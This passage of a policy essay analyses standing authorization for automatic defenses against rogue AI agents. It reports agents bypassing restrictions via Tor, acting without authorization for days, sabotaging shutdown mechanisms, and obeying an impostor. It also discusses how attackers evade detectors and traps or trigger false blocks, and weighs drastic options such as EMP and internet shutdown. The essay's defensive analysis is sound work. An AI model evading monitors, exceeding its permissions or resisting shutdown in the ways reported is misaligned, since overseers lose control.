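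UK AISI caught Mythos 5 through a trace of this kind. On July 28, general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the unauthorized actions had begun on July 25, so an instant automatic response to the same alert would have shortened an episode of about three days by at most an hour. A monitor designed to watch the test as it ran could have shortened it much more. Martin considers the lack of monitoring the failure common to all the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI.

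### The threats against the seven conditions

The ratings in the table apply to an automatic response to each threat, such as filtering a flood of traffic or pausing a misbehaving agent. Reversibility, feedback and liability therefore concern the defense's mistakes, as they did for the three existing defenses.

| | Flooding | Breaking in | Self-copying | Misusing access | Slow harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
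| Evidence so far | Projected | Observed under human direction and in agents' unauthorized actions | Some steps observed, the whole projected | Observed, mostly in tests | Short deceptions observed, long campaigns projected |
| Speed | Yes | Sometimes; hours to get in, seconds to destroy | Mainly while weights are leaving | Sometimes | No |
| Volume | Yes | Yes | Low at first | Yes | Yes |
| Recognizability | High for raw packets, lower for web requests | High for scanning, low for valid passwords | High for large transfers, low for paying copies | Low | Very low |
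| Local effect | Mostly | Yes, on the defender's network | Only at the developer or a cooperating host | Yes | Yes |
| Reversibility | Mostly, but lost service is gone | Mostly, but an outage can do lasting harm | High for a blocked transfer, lower for a suspended customer | Usually | Usually |
| Feedback on wrong actions | Poor | Fairly good | Fairly good, but an AI could fake complaints | Good | Fairly good |
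| Settled liability | Partly | Mostly, when owners act on their own systems | Partly, through contracts | Mostly, inside one organization | Mostly, inside one organization |

The liability ratings are the least certain because there are few precedents for a company wrongly shutting down another company's agent. Governments have so far paid more attention to who is responsible for the harm an agent does. After the Medicare breach, Australia's government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalize companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly". A review the government accepted also suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence for developers who do not take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

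Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". He did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law. A "failure to prevent" offence could push developers to pause their own agents at the first suspicion of an attack, since missing one might lead to prosecution, while a mistaken pause would only lose some work. The offence would not settle what a cloud company owes a legitimate customer whose machines it suspends by mistake.

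## Arguments for and against extending automatic response to rogue AI

Companies already let software drop floods, quarantine files and divert mail without asking anyone, so perhaps they should let it act against a rogue AI too. This argument from precedent has four steps:

1. Some defenses run safely enough without per-incident approval.
2. They do so because certain conditions hold, such as a need for speed and mistakes that are easy to undo.
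3. Enough of those conditions hold for the threats a rogue AI would pose.
4. Standing authorization can therefore narrow the gap between the speed of a rogue AI and that of its defenders.

### Do rare, large failures spoil the record?

A single rare failure can cause most of the harm a defense does, even if it makes few mistakes on ordinary days. Suppose an antivirus vendor's everyday false alarms cost its customers $100 million a year, and a faulty update costs them $5 billion once every ten years. Faulty updates then cost an average of $500 million a year, five times as much as the false alarms.

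A clean record is also limited evidence of safety. If a type of disaster has not happened in *n* years, its rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* a year, at the 95% confidence level. Twenty years without a disaster would not rule out an average of one every seven years. Microsoft's automatic containment dates only from 2023, so even a perfect record could not rule out one a year.

However, asking a person first does not prevent large failures either. A person entered the rule that took Cloudflare offline in 2013. That outage and the CrowdStrike crash were so large because a single change reached so many machines at once. Operators can prevent this by releasing changes in stages or capping how much any rule may block. Existing defenses are probably safe enough where such limits apply, but their record is little reassurance about software that could stop every copy of a widely used AI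 model at once.

### Do the conditions explain the record?

The history of these three defenses alone is weak support for automating anything new. Three cases are a small sample, and people may have accepted the automation for reasons unrelated to safety, such as vendors' default settings.

The conditions give a defender a reason to automate even without the historical precedents, because most of them change a quantity in the formula for acting first and reviewing later. As with flood and spam filtering, a faster threat does more damage during a check (*D*), and a larger volume raises the cost of checking (*r*). A threat that is easy to recognize raises the chance that an alarm is correct (*p*). Local effects, easy reversal and quick complaints all lower the cost of a wrong block (*W*). Settled liability changes none of these quantities, but it makes whoever sets the threshold more likely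 to count all the costs.

This argument for the conditions requires the defender to estimate those quantities for rogue AI from very few cases. The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but an intelligent opponent can change it.

### Provoking a defense into blocking the innocent

Unlike an incoming missile, a rogue AI could test a defense, learn what triggers it and then make it act against somebody else.

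Someone did this in October 2024 to Tor, an anonymity network that passes its users' traffic through volunteers' computers, called relays. The attacker sent connection requests with forged sender addresses to many machines around the internet, so that Tor relays seemed to be scanning for open services. Security systems automatically sent complaints to the companies that hosted the relays. According to *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), a post on the Tor Project's blog, the complaints began on October 20, and investigators traced the forged packets and had their source shut down on November 7.

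The attack took a few relays offline for a time and did not affect Tor's users, but some operators were still trying to get their accounts back when gus wrote. The attacker did not break into any relay. Most of the targets were relays that pass traffic only within the Tor network and have no reason to scan other machines, so someone who knew Tor could have seen that the complaints were implausible.

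Networks other than Tor are also exposed to this kind of forgery. In December 2024 a contributor to NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, wrote that many providers will blackhole an address after enough reports. When the contributor complained to one large hosting company, its engineer advised stopping the forgery on the contributor's own network, which could not help because the forged packets came from other networks. Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues at the University of Maryland found a similar weakness in national censorship systems, which often keep blocking a connection for a while after detecting a forbidden request. Forged traffic can make these systems block people who requested nothing forbidden.

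An attacker can also misuse the mechanism for stopping an AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of who may halt an AI system and on what evidence, cites an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed their display name to match its owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A rogue AI might similarly try to make a monitoring program look hostile so that the automatic response removes the monitor.

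### Slipping past a detector

An attacker can also try to keep the defense from acting at all. A machine-learning malware detector learns which features usually separate malicious files from harmless ones. Some of these features have little to do with what a program does, so an attacker may be able to change them without making the malware less harmful. Researchers have demonstrated this repeatedly. In 2019, for example, the Australian company Skylight Cyber got well-known malware past Cylance's machine-learning antivirus product.

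Persistence helps the attacker. If each altered version has an independent 1% chance of getting through, 300 versions give a 95% chance that at least one does. A person might give up long before 300 attempts, but software can keep trying.

An agent can avoid a trap simply because it has no use for it. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested AI agents against a mock database that contained decoys and a real weakness, a page that leaked a working access key. In two sessions with decoys, the agent read the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy. This shows that an intruder can miss the traps entirely, though two sessions with one small model are too few to show how often that would happen.

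### Secret rules, layers and limits

Defenders can make evasion harder by keeping their detectors on their own servers, as some antivirus vendors do. The attacker then has to test each version against the real system, where somebody may notice. If the defender has a 1% chance of noticing each test, the attacker has only a 5% chance of completing 300 tests unnoticed. Defenders can also change their rules often, or choose at random which actions to inspect closely, so that what the attacker learned from earlier tests may no longer be true.

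If the system's rules are secret, legitimate users cannot find out why it blocked them, which makes mistakes harder to correct. Secrecy also works poorly against an AI inside the organization, which might be able to read the rules or might have helped to write them.

A second line of defense is useful if it does something the first does not. In Ghifiardi's main experiment, an agent stole the records in all 20 sessions when a page leaked a real key, and in none of 20 sessions when the page had been removed. In another 20 sessions, the page offered a fake key, and the software cut off any client that used it. The agent again failed every time, and was cut off in 19 sessions. Removing the page prevented every theft on its own, so the fake key helped only by identifying the attacker. The model was far smaller than the leading ones, and even for that model, 20 failures are compatible with a true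 success rate of up to 16%.

Defenders can also assume that attackers will trigger some false alarms, and limit the automatic response to each alarm. A rule might block an agent for only 15 minutes, never block a listed emergency service, and block no more than ten agents an hour without a person's approval. Defenders can also check where an alarm came from. In a further test on Google's cloud, Ghifiardi's system accepted alarms only from a known sensor and rejected forged, repeated or outdated ones. The companies that hosted Tor relays could similarly have discounted complaints about connections that nobody completed, because an attacker who forges the sender's address never receives the reply needed to complete a connection.

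A well-disguised agent remains hard to recognize, but limits reduce the harm from misjudging it. The claim that rogue AI meets enough of the conditions is therefore strong for floods, mass scanning and large data transfers. For an agent that misuses access it was given, the claim holds only if the automatic response is mild enough that frequent mistakes are tolerable.

### Is slow reaction the problem?

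Several people in the security industry say that defenders who wait for approval will lose. Curt Aubley, chief executive of the security company Sevii, wants AI to act "without waiting for human approval at every step", though Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, would still have people approve isolating, restarting or patching high-value systems. Nichols (2026), in *AI is Already Powering Cyber-Attacks. Can it Power Cyber Defense?*, argues that defenders cannot respond effectively if they depend entirely on reviews at human speed. Aubley and Nichols both work for companies that sell security software. Sinkewicz (2026), in *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses*, reports that Yagub Rahimov, an AI security specialist, thinks human-led defenses may struggle against coordinated swarms of AI agents but sees no need to panic.

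Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, describes much of this as marketing in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). Attacks have been automatic since at least 1988, when the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet within a day. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins estimates that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". He says the defenses that prevent even the fastest attacks are not new and do not need AI.

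Hutchins's evidence comes from criminals. He says most of them have not adopted generative AI because they can buy tools that already work, but a rogue AI might not share their reasons. He also mainly criticizes AI-powered defense, and automatic defenses such as firewalls can act without either AI or anyone's approval. Someone could therefore agree with everything Hutchins says and still favor standing authorization for simple rules. Joe Slowik of Dataminr, which sells AI-based alerts, takes a middle position. He says people must remain part of cyber defense but refusing to use AI is no longer an option (Palmer, 2026, *Cybersecurity Teams Which Don't Leverage AI are "Doomed to Fail"*).

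A stronger objection to automating approval is that approval was rarely the main delay. In the incidents that OpenAI and UK AISI disclosed, the agents often acted for days or weeks before anyone noticed.

Where a reliable alarm exists, though, software can act on it quickly. In the test on Google's cloud, an attacker with a valid key logged in to a decoy, and the system refused the attacker's next request for data within about 0.3 seconds, while another client completed all 100 of its requests. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA says one of its designs can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted environment.

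Hugging Face's security staff and AI agents stopped the July 2026 intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own models only four days later, according to Perez. A government needs to know more than this to choose an international response. RAND, an American research organization, ran an exercise called *Infinite Potential* in which participants played senior US officials facing a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who was responsible emerged as a key need.

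Permission to stop an AI is also useless without the means to do so. Perez had two language models classify reports of harm involving AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop would have been possible for an informational or economic harm, such as a deepfake or fraud, what was missing was usually legal authority. For agents and physical machines, it was usually technical ability.

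In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) supports automatic response to accidents but objects to it for rogue AI. When AI systems get out of control by accident, for instance by reacting to each other too fast, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading during a crash. Disconnecting the systems ends the problem, and operators can soon reset the breaker. But an AI that deliberately resists control will adapt to each measure, so he wants officials to authorize increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

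But he also describes a brief period after an escape when a capable AI still depends on a few identifiable computers and has no backup copies. Officials could easily spend that whole period deliberating. His mildest measures against a hostile AI include isolating particular systems, and that step could be automated while people still decided on the later, harsher ones. He does not propose this, and it would work only if defenders recognized the escape in time.

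### From a rate limit to a disconnected data center

Some of the responses available to a defender cost far more than others when used by mistake. The table uses the formula for acting first, *p* > *W* / (*D* + *W*), with invented costs. It assumes that the agent would do $10,000 of damage while a person checked, and that checking costs nothing.

| Response | Who suffers from a mistake | How to undo it | Cost of a mistake | Act at once if *p* exceeds |
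|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit one agent's speed | Its user, through a delay | Lift the limit | $1 | 0.01% |
| Pause one agent | Anyone waiting for its work | Resume it | $20 | 0.2% |
| Revoke its keys | Also users of its sub-agents and of programs that share the keys | Issue new keys | $500 | 5% |
| Stop a computing job | Everyone who needs the job's results | Restart from the last saved state | $30,000 | 75% |
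| Disconnect a data center | All its customers, and their customers | Reconnect it and restart services in order | $5 million | 99.8% |

A rate limit does little harm and can give people much more time to respond. An agent that deletes 1,000 records a second would erase 100,000 in under two minutes. If the database accepted only ten deletions a minute from any one agent, erasing them would take almost a week. But a rate limit cannot help if a single action, such as publishing a password, does all the damage.

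A pause has to come from outside the model. In an experiment that Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. But a model only produces requests, which a separate program carries out, so a defender who controls that program can stop the agent whatever the model writes. A badly timed pause can still do harm. If an agent is paused after taking money from one account and before paying it into another, the books will be wrong. Chemical plants have the same problem on a larger scale, since an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent.

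Revoking an agent's keys has wider effects, because many agents delegate work to other agents. Under the design in *Law at the Speed of AI*, revocation also invalidates every credential derived from the original one, including those of sub-agents. This helps if the sub-agents are part of the attack, but a false alarm interrupts all their work too.

Stopping a computing job may destroy hours of results, and disconnecting a data center can cut off thousands of organizations unconnected to the suspect agent. Gruetzemacher nevertheless puts every measure that affects at most one data center in his lowest severity class. That makes sense compared with a national blackout, but it puts pausing an agent in the same class as an outage that could shut down a hospital's booking system.

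Expected damage can change the ranking. If the AI were about to steal model weights and the theft would do $1 billion of harm, the threshold for disconnecting the data center would fall from 99.8% to 0.5%. The operator would accept about 200 outages for each real theft. Few customers would tolerate that, and an attacker who learned the rule could cause outages at will, making the alarms even less reliable. Cutting only the outgoing connection of the machines that store the weights would prevent the same theft at a small fraction of the cost.

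### Stopping agents that people depend on

The harm from wrongly stopping an agent depends more on who uses it than on the agent itself. A shop may not notice if its ordering agent pauses for 15 minutes, but an ambulance service whose dispatching agent does needs staff ready to take over. Operators could exempt agents that do critical work, or require a person's approval before stopping them, but either measure would give a rogue AI a reason to seek out or imitate those agents.

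Legitimate agents can also behave like intruders. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, an agent had the correct key in its instructions but found the fake one planted as a trap, preferred it and lost its access. Such traps work well against people because an honest employee has little reason to touch them, but they are less reliable with AI agents that try whatever looks useful. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating use of the trap as strong but not conclusive evidence and responding with short, narrow blocks.

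Broadcasting a command to stop is worse. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) tested messages that halt an AI agent when it reads them on a web page, and every message also disrupted legitimate agents. In 250 legitimate tasks, two of the messages cut the agent's success rate to 0.8% and 1.6%. The least disruptive message that still worked against malicious agents reduced legitimate agents' performance by about three quarters. A usable stop command would have to halt agents only when their task is malicious, and none of the messages did so reliably.

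An automatic system that had to stop one dangerous AI agent might pause every agent running on the same model if it could not tell them apart, much as a faulty antivirus signature can disable every computer that receives it. Anthropic faced a similar problem on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, Perez writes. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until July 1. People made these decisions over national security concerns, and no automatic system was involved.

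### What could be done after a global escape

RAND scientist Michael Vermeer examined the options that would remain if smaller measures against a rogue AI had failed. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes that the AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and threatens catastrophe. It covers three options with global reach that the United States might carry out quickly by itself, and deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center.

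One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Even then, many computers might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold. The attack could cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might take it for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for success could be met.

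The study also considers several ways to shut down the internet:

- Withdrawing the routes announced by the largest networks would make most of the internet unreachable, but the United States would need simultaneous control of nearly all these networks, many of them foreign.
- Shutting down the 13 root servers of the domain name system looks easier, since nine of the 12 organizations that run them are American. But stored copies would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead of names.
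- Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The rest could still travel by satellite, private cable and more than a thousand smaller exchanges.

Each of these would at best contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove it while coordinating without the internet.

The remaining option is to release other software against the AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up processing power the AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they do not exist yet. A hunter/killer AI under tight control might be too weak to win, but giving it enough freedom to win might let it escape control too. These tools could also cause unintended damage, as the Welchia worm did on a smaller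 scale when it disrupted the networks it was repairing.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may offer no effective answer to a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide. Vermeer therefore recommends that governments prioritize preventing such an escape and agree on plans before a crisis, which could make faster and more local responses possible. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) similarly write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that shutting down an AI that runs only in data centers is technically fairly simple, but that it is unclear whether anyone could shut down one that has spread to personal computers.

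All of this raises the value of acting early, but it doesn't justify making the drastic measures automatic. A false alarm that shut down power or communications could affect billions of people. For that reason Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's study before publication, generally rules out automatic triggers for such measures and wants very reliable verification and a decision by the highest political authorities. He allows a possible exception, with extreme thresholds, if people had already lost the ability to respond.

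Less severe emergencies also lack an agreed trigger. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. Without such thresholds, nobody can write the criteria for a standing authorization, and officials who must approve each step have no agreed point at which to begin responding.
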